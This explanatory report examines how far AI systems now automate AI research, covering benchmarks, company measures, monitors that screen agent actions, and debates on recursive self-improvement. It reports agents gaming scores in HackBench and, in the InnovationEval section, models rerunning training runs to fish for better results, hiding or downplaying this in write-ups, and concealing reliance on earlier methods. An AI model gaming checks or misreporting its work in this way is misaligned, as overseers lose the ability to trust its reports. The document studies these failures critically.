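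Their test, HackBench, contains 169 records of agents doing machine learning research, each with at least one act of gaming. In 41 of them the agents gamed the score on their own, and in the other 128 the researchers had a model insert the gaming. The records contain a median of 264 commands, and typically only one of them games the score. The best monitor, Claude Opus 5, got 64.9 out of 100 on a measure that combines how many acts of gaming it found with how many of its accusations were right. Since every record contains gaming, the test doesn't measure how often a monitor would accuse an honest agent. Li and colleagues also noticed that agents rarely gamed the score when their instructions explicitly prohibited it, so clear rules, which are easy to write, seem to prevent much of the problem.

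A score can also stop being useful without anyone gaming it. University of Cambridge's *The Red Queen hypothesis* (2026) describes how self-improving agents stall once they have learned everything that a fixed test can distinguish. It proposes making the test harder as the agent improves. The Cambridge Machine Learning Systems Lab (2026) concedes that "improvement" stops meaning anything if the target can move freely, so the test gets harder in stages, as material does for students.

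Someone has to write those harder tests, and Li and colleagues tried using an agent running Meta's model Muse Spark 1.1. It designed benchmarks for other research agents, writing the tasks, reference solutions and grading rules, then revised them over ten rounds based on how well other models did. A language model checked each version for faults, such as answers left in files that the tested agents could read. People gave the agent either no direction, a single sentence of direction, or detailed instructions with selected source material.

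| Benchmark | Human direction | Score of Claude Opus 5 on the result |
|---|---|---|
| The agent's own choice | None | 98.0 |
| Judging replies to peer reviewers | One sentence | 83.1 |
| Judging replies to peer reviewers | Detailed | 65.9 |
| Avoiding research ideas that have already failed | One sentence | 90.7 |
| Avoiding research ideas that have already failed | Detailed | 84.4 |

Without human direction, the agent produced a test that a strong model could already pass almost perfectly, which left an agent little to improve. Detailed direction made the tests harder. Human help also worked partway through building a third benchmark, about bugs that harm training without obvious signs, when the agent's revisions had stopped making the tasks much harder. After three human instructions about how to build the tasks, Muse Spark's own score fell to 64.2, compared with 88.1 when the agent continued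 alone.

This evidence is limited because each benchmark had only ten tasks and only one run was done without direction. The detailed instructions also came with the source material, so either could have made the difference. Difficulty is easy to measure, but a benchmark's value depends on whether its tasks are worth solving. Li and colleagues say they don't yet know how to delegate that judgment, although they expect agents to need less direction as models improve.

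## How much AI research do AI systems now do themselves?

AI systems now do a growing share of the research and development at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. But similar models have done poorly when outside researchers asked them to complete a whole research project. Much of the difference arises because a company can count a task as led by AI even if a person chose it and checked the result, while the outside tests leave almost everything to the agent.

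### What the companies count

Anthropic wrote in its June 2026 report *When AI builds itself* that it was delegating a growing share of AI development to AI systems. It reported an eightfold rise in code per engineer, but warned that this overstated the gain in productivity. The amount of code is also a poor measure of research, because people may still have decided what the code was for.

Anthropic published a broader measure in September. In Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, the company estimates how much of its AI research and development AI itself performs. A Chinese news report, IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), describes the method:

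1. Anthropic sampled about 15,000 model-development tasks from its July work records, Slack messages and other documents.
2. It sorted them into 542 categories at different levels of detail, 378 of them at the finest level.
3. Claude investigated how people carried out these tasks and how much AI took part.
4. A separate Claude model rated the level of automation from 0 to 5.

The scale runs from 0 to 5 and comes from a list of more than sixty AI research tasks by Epoch AI, a nonprofit research group that tracks AI progress. At level 0, AI takes no part, and at level 5 it works without human involvement. Claude "leads" a task at level 4, where a person gives a high-level instruction, Claude does most of the work, and people only supervise.

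By this measure, Claude led about 26 percent of Anthropic's AI research and development in August 2026, up from less than 1 percent in February. It led or collaborated on more than 90 percent. It did none of the measured work fully autonomously, so people still gave the instructions and were responsible for the results.

The jump from 1 to 26 percent in six months may exaggerate how fast Claude's abilities grew. A task moves from collaboration to leadership if an engineer who used to approve each step of an experiment now reads only the final results, even though Claude may have become only slightly more reliable. If many tasks nearly counted as leadership in February, a modest improvement could move them all into that category. The sample also comes from written records, which may miss work that people do in conversation or in their heads, and Claude itself did the rating.

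People supervising at level 4 can't watch every action. Soni (2026), in *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work building its next AI models*, reported for Reuters that about 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering on Anthropic's main internal platform at any one time in August. Software screens each action before the agent takes it, and blocked about one in 47,000. According to IT之家, a second system flags about 100,000 transcripts a week for further checks, and about 50 go to human reviewers. These systems screen for dangerous behavior, so they don't help decide whether an experiment was worth running or its conclusion is right.

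In October 2025, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, announced the goal of building an "automated AI research intern" by September 2026 and a "true automated AI researcher" by March 2028. An intern carries out assigned work, while someone more senior picks the problem and judges the result.

OpenAI's more recent figures give some idea of how well its agents would do that job. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reported that the agents complete 46 percent of research tasks lasting two to four hours without human help. They succeed at 79 percent of checks on training runs but fail at 75 percent of complex coding tasks involving inference, the process of running a trained model. Some researchers' agents use up to $23,000 of computing a day. OpenAI said that "humans are still central to AI development."

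### What did Sol do when it trained Luna?

In July 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.6, a family of three models that includes the flagship, Sol, and the fastest and cheapest, Luna. OpenAI said Sol had post-trained Luna by itself. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol autonomously post-trained the smaller Luna model*, after Luna had finished its initial training, a researcher gave Sol a "fairly under-specified prompt" through Codex, OpenAI's coding tool. The researcher asked Sol to find the right training configurations, choose suitable processors, launch the training script and verify that everything was running correctly.

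Kathy Shi, an OpenAI researcher, said at the presentation that a team of senior researchers might previously have done this work, and that "the automated researcher is pretty close." Her colleague Jason Liu explained that most of the configuration already existed from Sol's own post-training, so Sol adapted that setup to a smaller model and ran the job rather than devising a training recipe from scratch. Liu estimated that this would otherwise have taken two staff researchers perhaps two extra weeks, but he still called it "a huge deal."

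Both descriptions can be right. Saving about four weeks of skilled work with one short prompt is valuable, and Sol had to work out many details itself. But people had designed the learning method and decided what kind of model Luna should become. The case resembles AlphaZero's move from Go to chess, where most of the design work was already done and adapting it took comparatively little effort, though with Luna an AI system did much of the adapting.

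OpenAI also tested Sol on internal research tasks, such as debugging research systems, improving training recipes and running experiments. Sol scored 16.2 points higher than its predecessor, GPT-5.5. But OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) rates none of the three models "High" for AI self-improvement. The 2025 version of OpenAI's safety framework defined that level as help equivalent to giving every researcher a highly capable mid-career research engineer as an assistant.

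The Decoder also reports that, over six months, the share of computing OpenAI devoted to running coding models internally grew a hundredfold, and its agents' token use grew about 22-fold. OpenAI acknowledges that these figures don't directly measure research progress. An agent can use many tokens repeating a failed experiment, for example.

### Can a model invent a training method?

Sol adapted a recipe that people had already gotten to work. Epoch AI's InnovationEval, described in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026), tests the harder task of inventing one. The model has to discover a machine learning technique as good as one from a recent paper it has never seen. To do this, it must think of an idea, write the code, run experiments, analyze the results and decide what to try next. The test bears directly on the middle version of the claim about manual design, that people must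 supply the learning method.

The paper in this first edition introduced Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), a post-training method. Distillation usually means training one model to match the token probabilities of another, typically stronger, model. In SDPO, a model learns from itself at a moment when it has more information:

1. The model answers a question and receives feedback, such as the error message from a program that crashed. If the verifier gives no explanation, a correct answer from another attempt can serve as feedback.
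2. The same model looks at its original answer again with the feedback in its prompt, and calculates how likely each token now seems.
3. Training shifts the model's ordinary probabilities, without the feedback, toward the better-informed ones.

The training signal for each token is roughly

signal = log p(token, given the question and feedback) − log p(token, given the question alone)

where both probabilities also take into account the answer up to that token. Suppose a program crashes because one line divides by the length of an empty list. The model originally gave a token in that line a probability of 0.6, but with the error message in view it gives the token only 0.15. The signal is log(0.15/0.6), or about −1.39, so training makes the token less likely. In lines that were fine, the two probabilities are almost the same and the signal is close to zero.

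GRPO, the method DeepSeek used for R1-Zero, has only one reward for the whole answer, so it would lower the probability of every token in the failed program. SDPO therefore gets much more information from each mistake. G-Zero makes a similar comparison using a hint instead of feedback, partly to decide which requests are worth practicing on.

Epoch asked GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 to beat a strong existing method. Each model worked in a sandbox without internet access and had 3,000 GPU-hours, equivalent to running one graphics processor for 125 days. Epoch then compared their improvements with SDPO's. It also tested newer models that had probably been trained on the SDPO paper, and ran Fable 5 again with access to the paper's text.

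| Model | Knowledge of SDPO | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | 35% of SDPO's gain on a generous reading, 15% after adjusting for speed |
| Claude Fable 5 | None | No real gain |
| GPT-6 Astra | Probably from training | Highest score of any model, but below SDPO's |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | Probably from training | Below SDPO's; abandoned its attempt to implement SDPO |
| Claude Fable 5, second test | Given the paper | Below SDPO's |

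Sol's score fell from 35 to 15 percent because its method made training much slower. A fair comparison has to give both methods about the same running time, since a slower one could otherwise look better just by using more computing. Owen and Bye also left out the part of the gain that came from outside the task's rules. The rest seems to have come from earlier methods that Sol had access to, so Sol invented little of it.

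Both models inflated their results by repeating nearly identical training runs when they stopped making progress, so that chance would make a useless method look better. The transcripts show that both recognized this would falsely raise their scores. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints" (saved versions of the model). In its write-up, it mentioned the reruns only in passing and for only some of the measures, while Sol left them out of its own. Owen and Bye think this was probably specification gaming, but they can't tell how much was intentional cheating and how much was confusion.

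The write-ups also oversold the ideas. They described in detail mechanisms that did little, and barely acknowledged earlier work, even where the models' own reasoning showed that they had relied on it. Human researchers build on earlier methods too, so the reuse isn't a fault in itself. But with write-ups like these, a person has to check where each idea came from and whether it helped, which uses up some of the time the agent was supposed to save.

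Knowing about SDPO helped the models less than one might expect. GPT-6 Astra got its score by partly reimplementing SDPO. It had searched the starting code for "SDPO" but never mentioned the method in its account. Fable 5.1 tried to implement SDPO but gave up after several negative experiments. The change it then presented as its main novelty contributed little to its score. Owen and Bye conclude that having ideas and carrying them out are both still bottlenecks.

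InnovationEval has used only one target so far, SDPO, which Epoch chose after it was known to work. This puts the models at a disadvantage, because many human projects fail and never lead to a paper. A good researcher given the same baseline and 3,000 GPU-hours might not have found anything as useful as SDPO, and Owen and Bye's summary reports no trial that tested this. Fable 5's failure to find a new method is therefore weak evidence that it is worse than a typical researcher.

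This objection applies much less to the runs in which a model already had the answer. Those runs didn't depend on a lucky idea and still fell short, so they are the more informative part of the test, though people can also find it difficult to reproduce a paper's full gains.

### What happens when agents do the whole project?

In July 2026, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues tested AI agents on research that has no single score to improve (*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*). They took the central questions of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, and had an agent work on each without access to the human findings. R&D World reports that the agents had computing credits, a virtual machine and the open web. The researchers who wrote the original papers then reviewed the agents' work as they would for a conference.

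The reviewers rejected both papers, giving one 2 out of 6 and the other 1. Their complaints included weak experiments, conclusions that the evidence did not support, shallow use of earlier research and nearly unreadable prose. David Africa, one of the reviewers, called the choices of method "bizarre" and thought they had been made after the fact. Two papers are a small sample, and reviewers who have spent months on a question may prefer their own approach, but judging faults such as unsupported conclusions doesn't depend much on taste.

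Radar Digital's *FrontierML*, a larger benchmark from November, reports a similar result. Five models fell short of the target on a set of 25 machine learning research challenges. The models had 12 hours and powerful graphics processors, and had to develop their own experiments and measures of success, whereas agents in AI4AI-Bench could check their ideas against a measure that people had chosen.

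Epoch AI has also tested models on tasks its own staff do regularly, such as graphic design and planning research projects (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026, *We tried to automate Epoch*). Models have to gather the context and use the tools themselves, and people grade the results as they would a colleague's work. In October the two highest-scoring models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, averaged 65 percent. In an earlier, smaller trial by the Epoch researcher Anson Ho, AI had failed every task.

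Kelly Hong tested six models in November, including the newer Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra. None met the standard for an employee, not even the two that lead Epoch AI's general index of AI ability, according to Epoch's *Our latest work*.

An average score like October's 65 percent is possible even when none of the work is acceptable. A report with correct figures, clear charts and good sources may meet most of the grading criteria and still be unusable because it misses the main finding.

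Epoch's tasks are closer to the planning, analysis and writing that surround experiments than to training AI models. An automated researcher would have to do both well.

### How can the high figures and low scores both be true?

A company that counts tasks can report that AI does a great deal of its research, even if the same AI usually fails when tested on whole projects. Suppose a project has ten stages, and an agent does each one well nine times out of ten. If the agent works alone and one bad stage ruins the project, it succeeds in 0.9¹⁰, or about 35 percent, of projects. If a researcher checks every stage and repeats the ones that went wrong, the agent can still do most of the work on nearly every project.

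This also explains why a 46 percent success rate can be useful to OpenAI. A researcher who assigns ten tasks in the evening might find four or five finished in the morning. The failures use computing time but take little human time, as long as they are easy to recognize. In InnovationEval they were hard to recognize, because the agents' reports made failures look like successes.

Even within one company, figures can vary widely depending on the definition used. According to The Decoder, Anthropic estimated in June that people made only a single-digit percentage of directional decisions. Two months later, by a different Anthropic measure, Claude led only 26 percent of the work. A project may involve hundreds of small choices about what to try next and one choice about its purpose, so an agent can make most of the decisions without making any very important ones.

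AlphaEvolve's faster matrix program cut Gemini's training time by only 1 percent, and research projects have the same kind of limit. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, a post about Kirgis and colleagues' study, applies Amdahl's law, a formula from computer engineering:

overall speedup = 1 / [(1 − p) + p/s]

Here p is the share of the original time that AI can speed up, and s is how many times faster that part becomes. If AI makes half of the work a hundred times faster, the overall speedup is 1/(0.5 + 0.005), or just under two. If it makes nine-tenths of the work a hundred times faster, the overall speedup is about nine. As s grows, most of the time soon goes to the part that people still have to do.

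The best outside evidence on the actual speedup comes from METR, which spent eleven weeks at Anthropic. Its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) uses internal data that outside tests lack, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help competitors. According to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), METR reviewed computing and staffing data and benchmark results for released and unreleased models, and interviewed about 15 employees.

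METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-defined tasks 1.9 times as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8 (Bot Mutiny, *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast*, 2026). Other reasonable analyses of the data gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. Including models from all developers lowered the estimate to 1.4, perhaps because the scores of Anthropic's older models understated their abilities, or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than other developers' models are.

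METR is confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain the acceleration. It tentatively guesses that AI assistance accounts for about 80 percent of the acceleration. This guess applies only to the recent pace, since other factors probably played a larger role in late 2025.

METR's conclusion about autonomy is consistent with the outside tests. As Globaia summarizes it, the speedup comes mainly from AI helping researchers. AI can't yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training by itself, though Anthropic's researchers described "signs of life." The pace of research could still have doubled, because good assistants can save researchers a lot of time without being able to run a project.

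A small experiment suggests that AI assistance is also improving. In METR's pilot study, *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), participants had eight hours of active working time to make a fine-tuning script run faster, using either Claude Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6, assigned at random. People using Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to reach the result that people using Opus 4.6 reached in eight, a speedup of 1.8. The study compared two models, so it doesn't show how much faster people work with AI than without it. The task also had a fixed goal measured by running time, and agents already do best at this kind of research.

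## Does learning games from rules show that AI research can be automated?

AlphaGo Zero immediately set off an argument about the future of AI. In October 2017 Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), called it evidence for his side of a 2008 debate with the economist Robin Hanson. They had debated whether a single AI system could suddenly surpass the rest of the world in ability, which they called "foom." Yudkowsky thought it could, while Hanson expected slower growth spread over many companies.

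### What Yudkowsky and Hanson saw in AlphaGo Zero

In the 2008 debate, Hanson doubted that a system's architecture, or basic design, mattered much compared with accumulated knowledge of each field and the specialized parts that many companies would build and sell. In his view, AI systems would have to acquire that knowledge field by field, which would keep them from gaining ability quickly in many fields at once. Yudkowsky replied in MIRI's *AlphaGo Zero and the Foom Debate* that AlphaGo Zero had discarded centuries of Go knowledge and played better as a result.

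Yudkowsky also pointed out that AlphaGo Zero was simpler than AlphaGo and that one company had built it without a market of suppliers. He was also impressed that Go programs had gone from never coming close to beating a professional to being far stronger than any person in about two years. Most of his case for foom had relied on AI systems improving themselves, but here a simpler design had produced a very fast gain without self-improvement.

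Hanson replied that computer science already had many simple, general tools that outdo people, such as methods for sorting lists or fitting a line to data, and that AlphaGo Zero was a good new one. But he said people solve most real problems by combining simple tools in complicated ways, and the hard part is usually managing the complexity. He saw no reason to think AlphaGo Zero was the last tool needed, or close to it. He thought AI progress, averaged over all the tasks in the economy, had been slow enough that human-level systems might take centuries.

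They would therefore look for different evidence. Hanson wanted to know how complex the strongest *broad* systems are, and one simple program that plays one game is little evidence of that. Yudkowsky expected critics to argue that Go is a closed world. They might say that the real world is full of facts that even a very fast learner can't pick up quickly. He asked them to write that assumption down and watch for evidence against it, because he thought relying on it would be disastrous if it was false.

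### How language models bear on the dispute

Language models are much closer to the broad systems Hanson wanted to examine. One base model, trained by one procedure, can learn to solve olympiad problems, write software and run errands in a simulated house. Hanson's comparison to sorting algorithms and line-fitting now looks too dismissive, because those methods are far narrower. Yudkowsky was right that a general design could achieve a lot.

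But language models became broad by absorbing human knowledge, which is the opposite of what Yudkowsky admired in AlphaGo Zero. They also need many specialized parts. AIDE², for example, made research agents much better by rewriting only the code around the model. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026) describes a workshop where an employee of a leading AI company said he was using internal AI tools to generate about a thousand new practice environments for training future models. This looks like the complexity Hanson predicted, except that an AI system was producing the parts.

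No company has yet left its rivals far behind, either. Yudkowsky suggested that others couldn't build AlphaGo Zero because they lacked Google's chips or DeepMind's expertise, but by 2019 outsiders had built comparable programs, including ELF OpenGo and KataGo. Language models therefore support Yudkowsky's view that general designs are powerful and Hanson's view that accumulated knowledge is valuable. They don't show how fast a system could improve once it does its own research.

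### The argument from games

People who cite AlphaGo Zero as evidence that AI research can be automated are relying on an argument like this:

1. Self-play has mastered hard tasks without task knowledge.
2. AI research can be specified and checked as games can.
3. Therefore AI systems can learn to do AI research from a specification.

The first premise is true of Go, chess and shogi, despite gaps in what the programs learned. But the conclusion doesn't follow even if both premises are true. Nim has shorter rules than Go and a perfect way to check the winner, yet programs like AlphaZero failed to learn it on larger boards. The argument must also assume that AI research resembles Go more than Nim, in that a learner with a partly correct idea does somewhat better than one with none. That assumption is plausible for much of AI research, since a slightly better training method usually gives a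 slightly better model.

The premise about specifying and checking is more doubtful. Board games meet several conditions that most problems don't. The most important for AI research are that success is clearly defined, that checking for it takes few resources, and that the goal stays the same.

### Is success as clear as in Go?

Success is easy to measure for some AI research tasks, such as making a program run faster. Toner and colleagues divide AI research into four levels, with engineering at the bottom, followed by running experiments, coming up with ideas, and setting strategy. In January 2026 they knew of no benchmarks for the top two levels. InnovationEval has since tested models on coming up with ideas, and they did badly. Tasks at higher levels tend to be what researchers call messy, meaning that their goals are imprecise, they depend on a lot of context or on other people, and their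 success is hard to measure.

Even the question of how much better a new training algorithm is than an old one may have no single answer. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) define the gain as the computing the old method needs to reach some result, divided by the computing the new one needs. One of their examples is a series of ever larger language models that all use mixture of experts, in which only part of the network processes each token. The gain over ordinary transformers, the design behind nearly all current language models, is always about 2, so there is no progress from year to year, but when the same models are compared with LSTMs, the networks that transformers replaced, they seem to improve by about 63 percent a year.

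The difference arises because the transformer's advantage over the LSTM grows with compute. An agent rewarded for progress relative to LSTMs could therefore raise its score by training larger models, without any new ideas. Someone has to choose a sensible comparison, which isn't necessary in Go.

### What does feedback cost?

AlphaGo Zero played 4.9 million games in three days, or about 19 a second, and every game ended with a definite result. Testing an idea in AI research can take hours or weeks of training. The table shows how many trials would have to run at once to complete 4.9 million in three days, depending on how long each trial takes.

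| Trial | Time per trial | Trials running at once |
|---|---|---|
| One game of Go in AlphaGo Zero's training | About 80 seconds | 1,500 |
| One experiment in Karpathy's autoresearch | 5 minutes | 5,700 |
| One final training run in AI4AI-Bench, at the time limit | 12 hours | 820,000 |
| One week-long training run | 7 days | 11 million |
| One InnovationEval project, if run on a single processor | 125 days | 200 million |

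Feedback in AI research isn't always slow, since the smallest experiments take only about four times as long as a game of Go. But small experiments can lead to wrong conclusions about large models. Gundlach and colleagues compared transformers with LSTMs using small networks of up to 29 million weights. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much computing as the transformer to reach a modest level of performance, and 29 times as much to reach a better one. By extrapolation, they estimate that at the computing budgets of 2023, an LSTM would need 352 times as much computing as an early form of the transformer.

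A researcher who tried both designs only on small models would have seen a good idea, but not that it was the most important one of the decade. Gundlach and colleagues think some algorithms may even do worse on small models but better on large ones. ASI-Evolve would have missed any of these, because it first tested every design as a very small model.

Slow trials also increase the compute needed to train an agent by reinforcement learning. R1-Zero was trained by comparing 16 answers to each question. If each answer were a research attempt that needed a 12-hour training run, a single comparison would take 192 processor-hours.

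But an agent that starts with a lot of knowledge needs far fewer trials, as AlphaEvolve did compared with AutoML-Zero. The time and compute that trials take are therefore a strong reason to doubt that a program could learn AI research from random weights, as AlphaGo Zero learned Go. They are a much weaker reason to doubt that a language model could do the research, since it has already been trained on what people have written about earlier experiments.

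### Who chooses the goal?

The goal of Go never changes, but researchers often have to decide what is worth pursuing. Chen and colleagues distinguish checking whether a result is good from choosing what is worth checking. Better verifiers can help with the first but not the second. Nearly all of the 1,250 papers in their survey study how a system improves toward a fixed goal.

Research can still advance far with a fixed goal. Gundlach and colleagues traced progress from 2012 to 2023 by how well models predict text, and that progress includes the switch to transformers. An automated researcher that only tried to improve text prediction could, in principle, have discovered transformers.

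But it would have missed other advances. Gundlach and colleagues note that training models to follow instructions made them much more useful without making them more efficient at learning to predict text. Someone had to decide that following instructions was worth training for. According to the *Technical primer* from the UK government's AI Security Institute (November 2026), AI systems in some projects now propose and test their own ideas, but people still set research priorities and judge which ideas and results to pursue.

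Some AI research, such as speeding up code or lowering a loss on small models, can be specified and checked like a game, but much of the rest can't. The success of learning games from rules gives some reason to expect AI systems to become very good at the first kind of work, and they largely have. It doesn't show that they can take over the whole research process.

### Does the human record show that only people can do it?

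The fact that people designed every past AI advance doesn't show that AI will always need people to design the next one. That argument is worse than the opposite one from games. Someone in 2015 might have thought that only people could ever design learning methods, or that machines would be able to once they were good enough. Under both hypotheses, we would expect people to have designed every method up to 2015, so the fact that they did doesn't favor either.

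In October 2017, AlphaGo Zero showed that a program could play Go at the highest level without learning from human games. A month earlier, the same reasoning would have led us to conclude that this was impossible, because every program that had beaten a top professional had learned from human games. This may be the most useful lesson from the game programs for AI research. Even if humans have been involved in every success so far, that is little evidence of what would happen without them.

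The record isn't perfect any more, either, since DiscoRL's learning rule and Claude Fable 5's CIFAR-10 speedup both came from machines.

Toner and colleagues give a more careful version of the argument, which they call the "expanding pie" model. AI takes over some research tasks, and researchers then find that further progress requires new kinds of work that AI can't yet do. Human work might then stay essential however much AI does. This view would become hard to defend if people at AI companies stopped finding new work that only they could do. It also gives no reason to think that any particular task will always need a person, because it concerns what AI systems can do at a given time.

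### How far could automated research go without more computing?

Suppose AI systems did learn to do all the work of AI researchers. Progress would not necessarily take off, because researchers also need computers to run experiments. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, work out when AI progress would keep accelerating by itself, with no growth in human staff or computing power. In simplified form, their condition is

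(return to research) × (effect of AI ability on research) × (effect of algorithms on AI ability) > 1

They measure AI ability in points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many benchmarks. Their rough values are:

- **Return to research: 1.** Both research effort and the efficiency of algorithms have been roughly tripling each year.
- **Effect of algorithms on AI ability: 6.5.** A 1 percent gain in efficiency adds about 0.065 points to the index.
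- **Effect of AI ability on research: 0.09.** Since coding agents appeared, each extra point has made AI research about 9 percent more productive.

The product is about 0.59, so a 1 percent improvement in algorithms leads, through better AI assistance, to a further 0.59 percent, then 0.34 percent, and so on, for a total of about 2.4 percent. The feedback more than doubles the original gain, but each round is smaller than the last. For the rounds to stay the same size, an extra point would have to raise research productivity by 1/6.5, or about 15 percent.

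The exact figures are not very reliable, because the 9 percent comes from engineers' reports of their own productivity and AI companies don't publish how much they spend on running AI for research. Cunningham and colleagues also think the effect has been growing, and they don't rule out crossing the threshold soon. Their model does show why fully automating research would not necessarily set off an intelligence explosion. AI systems could do all the research and still make slower and slower progress if new ideas became hard enough to find.

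Experiments already take most of the computing at AI companies. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that final training runs used only 10 percent of OpenAI's research and development computing in 2024, while experiments and other training used the rest. If researchers are already waiting for processors, a million more AI researchers would mostly have to wait too.

*What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?*, from the AI policy research organization GovAI, is more optimistic about what extra researchers could do. Only thousands of people work on the most advanced AI systems, and copies of an AI researcher could add the equivalent of millions more. GovAI thinks preliminary evidence suggests that this could overcome both diminishing returns and the difficulty of automating some tasks. More researchers could certainly plan experiments better and learn more from each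 one, but no one knows how far careful thought can replace experiments. Cunningham and colleagues mention one attempt to measure how easily researchers and computing can substitute for each other in AI research, but its results were inconclusive.

### How much past progress came from better algorithms?

If progress came mostly from larger computers, automating the design of algorithms would speed it up less. Gundlach and colleagues start from an earlier estimate that better algorithms made language models 22,000 times as efficient to train between 2012 and 2023. Over about the same period, the computing used to train them grew by a factor of roughly ten million. On a logarithmic scale, better algorithms therefore accounted for a little under two-fifths of the combined growth.

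To find out where the 22,000 came from, Gundlach and colleagues removed well-known improvements from small language models and measured how much more computing the models then needed. Together, all the improvements they tested, including the switch from LSTMs, cut the computing needed at that scale by a factor of 7.9. Multiplying the separate gains would have given 21.7, so the improvements partly overlapped. Likewise, a hundred small improvements that automated research agents find one at a time may be worth much less together than their separate scores suggest.

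At the scale of 2023 models, they could account for a gain of about 3,360:

| Change | Estimated gain at 2023 scale |
|---|---|
| From LSTMs to early transformers | 352× |
| A better balance between the size of a model and the amount of text it learns from | 3.7× |
| All the other changes they included | 2.6× |

The first two changes make up 88 percent of the total on a logarithmic scale, and both bring larger gains when a model uses more computing. Gundlach and colleagues conclude that limits on computing could slow both the discovery of better algorithms and the benefits from them. They also suspect that future progress will depend more on fundamentally new designs than on refinements. AI agents have so far been better at refinements, and few of ASI-Evolve's successful designs were novel.

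The same finding could make automated research more powerful. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) points out that if an algorithm's value grows with computing power, it may add much more ability on a large fixed computing budget than on a small one. AI companies already own enormous computing clusters, so if an AI system found a design as important as the transformer, a company might get a huge gain from it without buying more chips.

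Gundlach and colleagues extrapolated their estimates from tiny models to ones trained with vastly more computing, so small errors in how fast LSTMs improve with scale would alter the result. However, the two largest changes kept a majority share in their checks. The estimates also stop at 2023, so they leave out most of the reinforcement learning now used to teach models to reason. In a more recent estimate by Cunningham and colleagues, the computing needed to match GPT-2's ability to predict text fell by a factor of 700 from 2019 to 2026, or about 2.5 per year.

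According to Lorica, METR's study of Anthropic found no obvious bottleneck that would keep AI research from accelerating further over the next year. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) writes that, by naive extrapolation, full recursive self-improvement may be less than a year away. This conclusion goes beyond the evidence. METR wrote that much of what it saw but could not publish had several plausible interpretations. A computing bottleneck might also appear only after AI has removed most of the limits on human labor.

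### Why do experts still disagree?

Toner and colleagues found that participants in their July 2025 workshop often talked past each other because they had different pictures of how automation works. Besides the expanding pie, the workshop report describes three others:

- **Explosion:** AI does a growing share of research and makes it first 20 percent more productive, then 10 times, then 100 times. Bottlenecks give way because progress is so fast.
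- **Fizzle:** AI does more and more of the research, but each improvement is harder to find, and abilities level off early.
- **Amdahl's law:** The tasks AI can't do hold back the overall pace.

More data may not settle which of these views is right. For example, AI models at the time had trouble using a mouse and keyboard. Someone who expects slow progress can take this as a sign of limited general intelligence, while someone who expects fast progress can blame poor software tools that companies will soon fix. They also disagree about what it means when AI automates more research tasks. Those who expect fast progress see the start of a feedback loop, while those who expect slow progress see AI completing the tasks that were unusually easy to describe and check. Despite this, the workshop's participants broadly agreed that an intelligence explosion is possible and that governments should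 prepare for one now.

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, take an intermediate position. They expect AI to keep improving quickly and take recursive self-improvement seriously, but they think most tests of it rely on tasks whose results are easy to verify. They see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on those tasks and its performance on open-ended ones. They plan to repeat the open-ended test in which reviewers rejected both of the agents' papers, using better models each time. This would provide evidence that the game results can't, because the agents have no score to raise. If experts began to accept later agents' papers, the chasm would be closing.

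AISI doesn't predict how far or how fast automation will go, and says there are reasons for progress to slow down as well as speed up. It uses "recursive self-improvement" to mean a process that needs no human intervention. Under that definition, Anthropic's models had not reached it in August 2026, even though AI was probably already speeding up the research. So some disagreements about whether recursive self-improvement has begun are only about what the term means.

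People at the workshop also disagreed, much as Yudkowsky and Hanson did, about whether an AI system able to do AI research would be good at most other things. Some thought this was obvious, while others thought the system would need costly data from each new field. Toner and colleagues trace the dispute to how much data such a system would need to learn a new task, and whether it could avoid slow trial and error in the physical world. Cunningham and colleagues consider a "narrow" acceleration, in which AI gets rapidly better at improving algorithms but much more slowly at other useful work. Kapoor and colleagues add that even very capable systems would change society only as fast as people and organizations can adapt. For instance, AI may speed up drug discovery, but clinical trials would still take years unless people also found ways to make testing faster.
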